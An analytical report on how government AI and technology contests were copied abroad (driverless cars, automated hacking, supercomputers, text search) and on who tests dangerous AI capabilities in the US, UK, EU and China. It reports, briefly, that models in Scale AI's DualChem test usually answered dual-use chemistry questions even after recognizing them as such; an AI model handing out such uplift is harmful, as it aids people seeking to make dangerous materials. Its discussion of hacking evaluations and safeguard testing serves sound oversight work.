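Institutions abroad copied American contests in automated hacking and text search, and probably in driverless vehicles. None of those contests ranked countries, so governments had no position to defend. Supercomputing has had a world ranking since 1993, and American, Japanese and Chinese leaders have all cared about first place, but most large supercomputer purchases also had other causes.

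### Driverless vehicles

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA decided in 2003 to pursue the goal with a prize contest, according to its report to Congress (DARPA, 2006). Vehicles had to cross the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard and no remote control. In 2005 the teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start.

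| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles in a mock city, with traffic |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None (the best went about 7 miles) | 5 | 6 |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million, Stanford | $2 million, Carnegie Mellon |

The fifth finisher in 2005, a very large truck, took almost 13 hours, over the ten-hour limit. But 22 of the 23 vehicles went at least as far as the best vehicle of 2004. DARPA credited this progress to the competition. It spent $9.8 million on the 2005 contest, including the prize, while the teams found their own sponsors, such as Volkswagen and General Motors. The teams also had to publish papers describing their vehicles.

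Vehicles in the 2007 contest had to merge, park and cross busy junctions. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that 150 officials with copies of the California driver's handbook judged the qualifying rounds and the final. *Urban Challenge*, a page by NREC, the Carnegie Mellon center that helped build the winning car, reports that the car beat Stanford's by 20 minutes. DARPA held no further contest of this kind. Google started a driverless car project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams.

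China's National Natural Science Foundation held its first Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge that same year. The contest was part of a ten-year research program on machine vision and hearing that the foundation had started in 2008, and it let researchers test their work on real vehicles. *AI and Intelligent Vehicles Future Challenge (IVFC) in China* (Wang, 2017) put the whole program's budget at 190 million yuan, or about $32 million. ITU (2017), which published the proceedings of the conference where Wang spoke, put it at about $27 million. By either figure, the program cost around $3 million a year, less than a third of what DARPA spent on its 2005 contest.

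*TiEV* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Tongji University in Shanghai, called the Chinese contest "China's similar event of DARPA urban challenge". The timing and format also make copying likely, but they don't prove that the foundation's officials acted because of DARPA. Some of the equipment certainly came from the American contests. Tongji's car carried a 64-beam Velodyne laser scanner, a design that Velodyne's founder had developed for his own entry in 2005.

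The Chinese contest was open to foreign teams at first. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023) lists Italy's University of Parma among the entrants in 2009, alongside China's National University of Defense Technology. The number of teams grew from six that year, by Wang's count, to 29 in 2017. Xinhua's *China's intelligent vehicle challenge explores multi-agent embodied interaction* (2025) reports that the 14 teams in the 15th round, which the foundation helped organize in December 2025, all came from universities in China and had to cope with humanoid and four-legged robots in traffic.

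Nobody could use the results to rank the two countries, because their cars drove different courses in different years. If the contests led either government to spend more, they did so by showing what was possible.

The Chinese military runs a separate series. Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs* reported that the military's equipment department sponsored a 2016 contest for unmanned ground vehicles, with 73 teams in the preliminary round. The fifth contest in the series was in 2023, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. CSET also found a test of very cheap drones whose winners could get onto procurement lists. DARPA had similar aims when it displayed the five vehicles that finished in 2005 at the Pentagon to win over the armed services. The company that built the slow truck moved its technology into an army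 supply vehicle.

### Automated hacking and repair

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether computers could find, prove and repair software flaws without human help. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Each team's system defended programs written for the contest and scored points for repairing flaws, keeping the programs running and demonstrating flaws in its opponents' copies. DARPA offered nearly $4 million in prizes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and spent $55 million on the whole effort, according to Reuters' *Geeks win millions for teaching computers to battle each other* (2016).

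The winning system, Mayhem, then competed against 14 human teams and finished last, although it was ahead of some of them in the first ten hours. DARPA moved the research into separate programs and did not plan a second contest.

*Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a CSET study, traces the contest's influence in China. Chinese policy journals had followed the contest since DARPA announced it. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank, compared Mayhem's early lead over human hackers to the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over a champion of the board game Go. In a 2017 article on what China should learn from American work on automated attack and defense, he urged the country to speed up its own development of such systems.

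Later that year, China held its first Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan. The organizers tried to recreate DARPA's contest, and teams decorated their server racks in the same style. The supervisors were the education ministry, the internet regulator and a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, and the National University of Defense Technology won. A source told Cary that one Chinese team had entered code published by a participant in DARPA's contest.

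Cary's evidence of copying is much stronger than the evidence that the vehicle contests were copied, because an influential official cited the American event and the Chinese organizers reproduced its format within 14 months. But Xu had other reasons for concern. AlphaGo had impressed him, and in spring 2017 the WannaCry attack had disabled computers around the world, including in China. DARPA's contest probably determined the form and timing of the Chinese effort, but the interest in automated hacking would have existed without it.

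China had held at least seven of these contests by 2021. The organizers stopped trying to attract foreign teams, and the military took a larger role. In 2021 a laboratory under the military's equipment development department ran a contest in which an automated system helped two people compete. Cary points out that DARPA was paying for research on the same kind of teamwork between people and automated systems.

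We can't tell how much China spent. The prizes were only about $50,000, in line with a government policy of keeping rewards small. Cary argues that political pressure on universities and companies mattered more than the prizes. He also suspects that state hackers are ready to adopt the resulting tools. His main evidence is a report in *MIT Technology Review* that officials had used techniques from other hacking contests for surveillance in Xinjiang.

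The best-documented turn to secrecy came in those other contests, where people rather than machines hack commercial products. Chinese teams had competed at Pwn2Own, an international event whose organizers report each flaw to the product's maker. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, criticized this practice. No Chinese team took part the following year, and China started its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. A 2018 regulation requires participants in Chinese contests to report flaws to the government first, though organizers can still announce the winners.

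American writers soon used China's contests to argue for new ones at home. Cary recommended public competitions with prizes large enough to turn the winners into businesses. Schneier wrote in *AIs as Computer Hackers* that DARPA had "inexplicably" never repeated its event.

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023. Cary thanks the challenge's first program manager, Perri Adams, in his study, so she probably knew his argument. But that doesn't show China's contests persuaded DARPA. The language models behind chatbots had just become much better at working with code, which was reason enough to try again.

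The new contest put more weight on repair. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis written partly by people who helped run the contest, describes the scoring. An immediate repair earned 6 points and an immediate proof that a flaw existed earned 2, and both rewards shrank to half by the deadline. Attacking other teams earned nothing. A system could earn up to 7 more points by submitting its proof matched to the right repair, but it could lose as many for a wrong match. Inaccurate submissions also reduced a system's score. If half of its submissions on a project were wrong, it lost 6% of its points for that project.

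The organizers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. They wrote most of the flaws themselves so that the language models could not have seen them in training. The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025):

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
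| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

DARPA's announcement in one place describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 of 54 is 80%. The systems in the final also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the organizers reported them to the software's maintainers.

Part of the improvement came from a rule change. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw existed before it could earn points for repairing it, which held back systems that were better at repair than discovery. The final dropped this requirement. Language models also improved during the year, and the finalists had much larger computing budgets.

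The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, as the winning team explained in *ATLANTIS* (2025). That team included researchers from South Korea. Open release lets hospitals and volunteer programmers use tools that DARPA paid for, along with foreign intelligence agencies. DARPA accepted that risk and offered the teams another $1.4 million to bring the tools into software used by hospitals, utilities and other essential services.

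### Supercomputers

Researchers in Germany and the United States have published the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993, using results that the machines' owners choose to submit. The list is not a government program, but governments paid for most of the machines that have ranked first.

The test, called High Performance Linpack, measures how quickly a machine solves a huge set of equations in which every unknown appears in every equation. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 arithmetic operations. Speeds are now in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. A set of 10 million equations would keep the current leader, at 2.198 exaflops, busy for about five minutes:

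(2/3 × (10⁷)³) / (2.198 × 10¹⁸) = 303 seconds

Such equations suit fast machines because they require a lot of arithmetic on each number fetched from memory. In simulations of weather or airflow, each point usually interacts only with its neighbors, so processors spend most of their time waiting for data. A second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), imitates this kind of work. The table combines each machine's Linpack speed with the scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

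| Machine | Country | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | United States | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | Japan | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | United States | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |

LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 1.4 times as fast on the more realistic test, although Fugaku dates from 2020. A government that wanted the best machine for climate research could reasonably buy one that ranked lower.

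Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer built to model climate and earthquakes, took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2002 with about five times the speed of the fastest American machine. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's compilers, called it "Computenik", after the Soviet satellite that had alarmed Americans in 1957. Scientists also worried about performance on research problems, because the Earth Simulator reached 65% of its theoretical top speed on a model of the global atmosphere, while American machines often reached less than 10% on such work.

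The Japanese machine fairly clearly influenced American budgets. Supporters of more spending cited it, and in May 2004 the Energy Department gave a team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory $25 million to start building a faster computer for civilian science. Later that year Congress authorized $165 million over three years for high-end computing, though an authorization doesn't supply the money.

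Blue Gene/L, the computer that regained first place for the United States in November 2004, was planned before the Earth Simulator took the lead. IBM had started its Blue Gene project in 1999 and agreed in 2001 to build Blue Gene/L with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The United States would therefore probably have recovered the lead even if nobody in Washington had reacted to the Earth Simulator.

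Japan later argued openly about the value of first place. At a budget hearing in November 2009, the politician Renho asked what was wrong with being second. Her panel recommended nearly freezing funding for the K computer, which its builders had promoted as a future world leader. Scientists protested, the government restored most of the funds, and the K computer took first place in June 2011.

China first topped the supercomputer rankings in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, which ran mainly on American processors from Intel and Nvidia. President Barack Obama mentioned the machine in his State of the Union address two months later, while calling for more spending on research. Tianhe-2, also built around Intel chips, held first place from June 2013 until Sunway TaihuLight replaced it in June 2016. TaihuLight used Chinese processors and stayed first through 2017. By then China had 202 machines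 on the list and the United States had 143, but many of the Chinese entries were ordinary commercial servers that did little scientific computing.

In November 2014, with China's Tianhe-2 in first place, the Energy Department announced $325 million for two new machines, Summit and Sierra. Summit took first place in June 2018. Chinese competition may have made the purchase easier to defend, but the department replaces its largest machines every few years anyway, partly because it uses them to simulate nuclear weapons tests instead of conducting real ones.

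The United States also tried to slow China down. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four institutions linked to the Tianhe computers on its Entity List, the trade blacklist it later used against face recognition companies. It officially cited suspected work on nuclear weapons, not the ranking, though the ranking had made the machines conspicuous. The ban kept Intel from supplying chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. Chinese engineers designed a replacement chip and by 2018 had raised the machine's Linpack speed by about 80%. The restrictions gave China another reason to make its own processors, but they don't explain the origin of TaihuLight, whose builders had already used Chinese chips in a machine completed in 2011.

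**China leaves the list and returns.** China then stopped submitting its best machines. TechSpot dates this to 2023 and attributes it to worsening relations with the United States, but some important machines were missing earlier. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation on a new Sunway machine that its owners had not submitted. TechSpot's explanation is plausible because an entry on the list names a machine's processors and the network that connects them, which could help American officials decide what to restrict. In April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven more Chinese supercomputing organizations to its blacklist.

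One of the seven was the national center in Shenzhen, which now houses LineShine. LineShine entered the rankings in June 2026 as the first Chinese machine in first place since 2017, according to TOP500 (2026). It led El Capitan by more than 20%. Experts told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that the result might be better evidence of China's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its position in AI. LineShine uses Chinese processors, so its builders had less to fear from disclosing the design.

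Both countries treated the result as national news. Shenzhen Government Online celebrated the ranking, and the American outlet Fox Business ran the headline *Computer wars heat up as Chinese supercomputer tops all US machines*. But the ranked test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, while companies train AI models with shorter, less precise numbers. Most of the companies with the largest AI data centers don't submit them to the list.

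Secrecy made the ranking misleading for several years, because entry is voluntary and the list leaves out any machine that a government prefers to hide. American machines were in first place on the lists from 2022 to 2025, so a reader might have concluded that China had fallen behind.

### Text search

Japan, Europe and India copied TREC, NIST's text search contest, without becoming its rivals. They kept its use of shared documents and pooled judgments but changed the languages.

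A Japanese government research center started NTCIR in the late 1990s and held its first workshop in 1999. It began with Japanese and English and later added Chinese and Korean. Japanese needed its own test because it is written without spaces between words, so a search system must first split the text into words. An American collection of English news couldn't test how well a system did this.

Europe's contest, CLEF, grew out of TREC. From 1997 TREC included a task in which a person asks a question in one language and the system finds documents in another. European institutes helped NIST prepare the questions and judge the results. In 2000 they took over the European languages and ran CLEF as a separate contest, with help from NIST and support from the European Union. TREC used Chinese documents for its cross-language task that year and Arabic documents for the next two years.

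India's FIRE followed in 2008, starting with Bengali, Hindi and Marathi. These languages have many word endings, and researchers had few shared collections of text for testing their systems. The organizers could use the software and procedures developed for the older contests.

This cooperation spared NIST from having to find people who could judge documents in Marathi, and spared a laboratory in Kolkata from having to invent a way to score search systems. Researchers moved freely among the contests, with Chinese universities regularly entering TREC and American groups entering NTCIR and CLEF. The agencies that funded these contests wanted better tools for their own languages. TREC influenced how they spent their money, but none of them was trying to overtake another country in the rankings.

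### When copying led to rivalry

Japan's experience suggests that rivalry did not come only from bad relations between governments. Japan remained a close American ally, and in 2002 researchers from the two countries were cooperating on text search while American officials worried about the Earth Simulator. Japan could take first place on the supercomputer list only if the United States lost it. In text search, a better system for Japanese did no harm to American laboratories, and it came with test data they could use.

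TREC also gave participants less to boast about. Its conditions of entry forbid advertising based on the results, and its many tasks produce no overall winner. TOP500 publishes a single ranking and gives each machine's country, so a newspaper can report a national victory without any analysis.

The hacking contests show that countries can be rivals without a shared ranking. China had no reason to care whether its systems would have beaten Mayhem, but an intelligence agency can directly use an automated way to find flaws. DARPA helped start TREC because intelligence analysts needed better search, yet that contest stayed open to foreigners, so military usefulness alone doesn't explain why the hacking contests were different. Control of the results also mattered. TREC's teams described their methods at a public workshop, while security agencies and the military oversaw the Chinese hacking contests.

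The four cases differ in too many ways for us to isolate one cause, but they allow a rough judgment about how rankings affected funding. Japan's quarrel over the K computer shows the most direct link between a ranking and a budget, because the politicians were arguing about first place. The list also contributed to the American funding of 2004, although the Earth Simulator would have worried climate scientists without it. The dates show that Blue Gene/L was not a response to the Earth Simulator, and the department had strong reasons to buy Summit whichever country ranked first.

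## Who tests dangerous AI capabilities for governments now, and who sees the results?

The United States, Britain, the European Union and China all test advanced AI models for risks or require developers to do so, but the public sees only some of the results. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Body | Can it require a test? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | No | Assessments of Chinese models, and guidance on testing |
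| National Security Agency (United States) | Not under the June 2026 order | Neither the hacking benchmark nor its threshold |
| UK AISI | No | Trends across many models, and some reports on named models |
| EU AI Office | Yes, and the European Commission can impose fines | Mainly what developers publish themselves |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, before a public launch | The names of approved services |

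### One American center, three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023. The institute couldn't compel companies to cooperate, but leading developers agreed to share their models. In 2024 it and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results.

The Trump administration first planned to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name. An early draft of the press release also left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept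 Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. FedScoop judged that the center's main role was more or less the same as the institute's.

The second renaming almost certainly happened at the end of September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29 that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order applies throughout the executive branch, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, uses the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

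The center's mandate changed much more in 2025 than in 2026. The original institute was supposed to advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice. In 2025 the Commerce Department added several duties concerning foreign countries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current version, which keeps those duties but replaces "AI" with "SI". The center must assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international SI competition". It must also look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, oppose unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

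The two versions have few differences. One is that the 2025 text, which SSTI reproduced in part, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in work on voluntary standards, while the current text refers only to NIST staff.

The center therefore tests models for danger, reports on how the United States compares with its rivals, and promotes American interests abroad. This combination gives officials a reason to publicize a Chinese model's weaknesses and keep quiet about an American model's, though it doesn't make the center's measurements wrong. That incentive was not part of the design when NIST ranked face recognition programs from both countries by the same procedure.

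### The June 2026 order

In 2026 the White House created a separate, classified test of hacking ability. Some officials had compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The resulting policy was much weaker. The White House postponed a signing ceremony for the executive order on May 21 because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump signed the order privately on June 2, after his staff cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

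The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design two things. The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary framework, which works roughly as follows:

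1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US systems, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, for example companies that run critical infrastructure.

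The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. A developer that planned to release a model to its partners on October 31 could give the government access from October 1.

This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. Under the order, a developer can decline to take part, though the Commerce Department has other powers over companies, including export controls. The benchmark covers only hacking, while biological and chemical risks remain part of CAISI's unclassified work. The order doesn't name CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role.

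The White House completed the framework but didn't publish it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

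Outsiders know who decides whether a model is covered, but not which criteria it must meet. They also can't check how many developers have asked for a decision.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

The Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in a *Wall Street Journal* report (relayed in Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, June 10, 2026). In November, the Associated Press wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

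The publication list on NIST's website shows that this is too broad. It includes CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, six days after Hsiao's article. It also has an entry for GLM-5.3, released on August 14.

The list also includes two guidance documents that almost certainly came out after the September 29 order, because they use the term "super intelligence". One covers how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. The other, a draft open for comment until February 22, 2027, covers how to measure uplift, or how much an AI model adds to what a person could already do. NIST's list doesn't date these entries, so one or both may have appeared after the Associated Press story. Later, that story makes a narrower claim, that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems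 performed.

None of the reports that CAISI has issued alone since June concerns an American model. A joint exercise by CAISI and UK AISI, listed between the two GLM models, may concern one. The list shows only the opening words of each entry, and you can't tell from them what the institutes tested.

The asymmetry also seems to be older than the reported order. In CAISI's first year under that name, the only developer named in the assessments on NIST's list was DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The joint test of an American model before its release took place earlier, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. If the *Journal*'s sources were right, the June order may have stopped reports that the center was preparing, or formalized what it was already doing.

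There are other possible explanations. The Chinese models in question are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without their developers' cooperation. It usually sees unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, and a developer might stop cooperating if CAISI published embarrassing results. But that risk can't explain its silence about American models already on sale, which it can test like any other customer. Its public 2025 assessment of DeepSeek included some scores for several American models, but only for comparison with the Chinese ones.

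Two other sources of scores are easy to confuse with CAISI's own reports. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation has a public leaderboard but doesn't test for dangerous capabilities. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, which it had developed with CAISI. It contains 600 "dual-use" chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could help someone make either a useful material or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered around half the questions correctly on average, with the best scoring about 67%.

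The models usually answered questions even when they had recognized them as dual-use. DualChem reflects an official priority, since the government chose chemistry as the subject, but a private publisher released it. A government that doesn't want to release its own results can still let a partner release some.

### A small center with an uncertain chain of command

The Associated Press put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. DARPA spent roughly $10 million on its driverless car race in 2005, without adjusting for inflation. As of September 30, none of the center's six teams was hiring, including the teams that test hacking, chemical and biological risks and the one that assesses leading models before release.

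The administration hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

It isn't clear who supervises CAISI's staff. NIST's careers page describes CAISI as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director. But on October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official said problems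 coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. Their accounts are consistent with NIST's page, since an informal arrangement can exist alongside the official one. But they leave it unclear who could stop CAISI from publishing a finding or make it change one.

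### Britain: voluntary access and a larger budget

UK AISI began in 2023 as a government task force and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, four months before Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of its American counterpart. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, consistent with the Associated Press comparison.

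The institute is not a regulator, and no law requires developers to let it test their models. Its influence comes from its staff and computing power, and from developers' interest in what it finds. It can give a company detailed results before a model is released, and later publish a shorter account or none at all.

In a 2024 description of its approach, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers couldn't manipulate the tests. It also reserved the right to withhold commercially sensitive information and anything that affected national security. It has still published a good deal, including Inspect, free software that other testers can use to run evaluations.

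The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. The institute found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from around 10% in early 2024. It presented most of its findings as trends rather than as scores for named models, so readers could see how quickly a dangerous skill was improving without learning which company was ahead.

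### The European Union: the power to demand access

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, partly to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to it, including the source code. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

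The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate that number by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trained. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would be just above the threshold:

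6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The threshold is based on the size of the training run rather than on what the model can do, so it is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model. The NSA, by contrast, must measure hacking ability first. A smaller model that is unusually good at hacking could fall below the threshold, but the Commission can also designate such a model individually.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. The EU's AI Act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk, try to break their safeguards, and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the 2025 code of practice also promised to send the AI Office a report on each such model. The law protects trade secrets, so the public mostly sees the summaries that companies choose or have to publish. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million over three years for outside help testing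 for biological, chemical, hacking and other risks, which suggests it didn't expect to do all the work with its own staff.

### China: approval before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has the most direct control over what reaches users. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company tests the service itself or hires someone to do it, and officials can run their own tests before approving the service.

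A 2024 technical standard, which later became a national standard, explains how to test. It lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company must check at least 1,000 answers by hand, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of sampled forbidden questions and no more than 5% of sampled legitimate ones.

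These tests mostly evaluate safeguards, many of which are for political censorship. A service could pass by refusing forbidden questions even if the underlying model was very good at designing a cyberattack. The regulator had listed 346 registered services by March 2025, but it doesn't publish how well each one did. The lists do show Chinese users that a chatbot passed, which is more than American users can learn about the NSA's test.

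Other state-backed institutions test for dangerous capabilities but lack the regulator's authority. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has run an AI safety benchmark since 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for risks including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. It judged that none of the models crossed its "red lines". Like CAISI, the laboratory assessed a rival country's models, but it included its own country's models in the same report.

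In February 2025 several Chinese institutions, including the Shanghai laboratory and Tsinghua University, introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to safety institutes abroad. It is a network of existing organizations, so it doesn't give China a single testing center like UK AISI.

### An international network without "safety" in its name

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

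In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suited an American administration that had dropped the word "safety" at home, and it describes the network's technical work fairly well. Members have published key practices and open questions for evaluating AI. In one joint exercise, they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages to see whether safeguards worked as well in Kiswahili or Telugu as in English.

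The network can't order a company to submit a model or a member to share what it knows. Its joint exercises mainly help the institutes measure the same thing in the same way. That makes their published results easier to compare, but classified results stay with the country that produced them.

### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

The White House treats hacking ability as a matter of national security, and the June order classifies the benchmark from the start. The order also promises developers protection for their intellectual property and safeguards against leaks and insiders. Without these protections, companies would have less reason to share unreleased models voluntarily.

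Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that no model has seen before. UK AISI's concern about manipulation is similar. These are reasons to hide the questions, but not the scores. NIST, for example, has for years published error rates for face recognition while keeping the photographs it uses in the tests secret.

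Critics of secrecy worry mostly about mistakes and political pressure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. She also points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. She proposes bringing in outside assessors with security clearance while keeping the benchmark classified, and does not ask for all the results to be made public.

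Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded center might test more models but publish less about them. The agency compared its work to car safety testing, in which government researchers crash new cars and share the results with the public.

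The comparison works better for safeguards than for hacking ability. Car buyers can use safety ratings to avoid a car that protects its passengers badly, and a business could use safeguard scores in the same way to choose a model. But criminals and foreign intelligence agencies can also use hacking scores to identify the model most worth stealing or misusing. This is a reason to withhold some details of a dangerous-capability evaluation, at least until the developer has improved the model's protections. The reason is even stronger for Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download them, yet CAISI has continued to publish evaluations of those models.

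## How do governments measure how far behind a rival's AI is?

CAISI looks for an American model that does about as well on its tests as a new Chinese one, then counts the months between their release dates. This gives a capability lag, the estimated number of months by which one model or country trails another on a set of tests. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models. The tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of about two months.

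### Nine tests, one score

CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table compares V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
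| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All fields | Ability score (95% interval) | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

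A simple average of the percentages would treat an easy task and a hard one alike, and it couldn't include models that had taken only some of the tests. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

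p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

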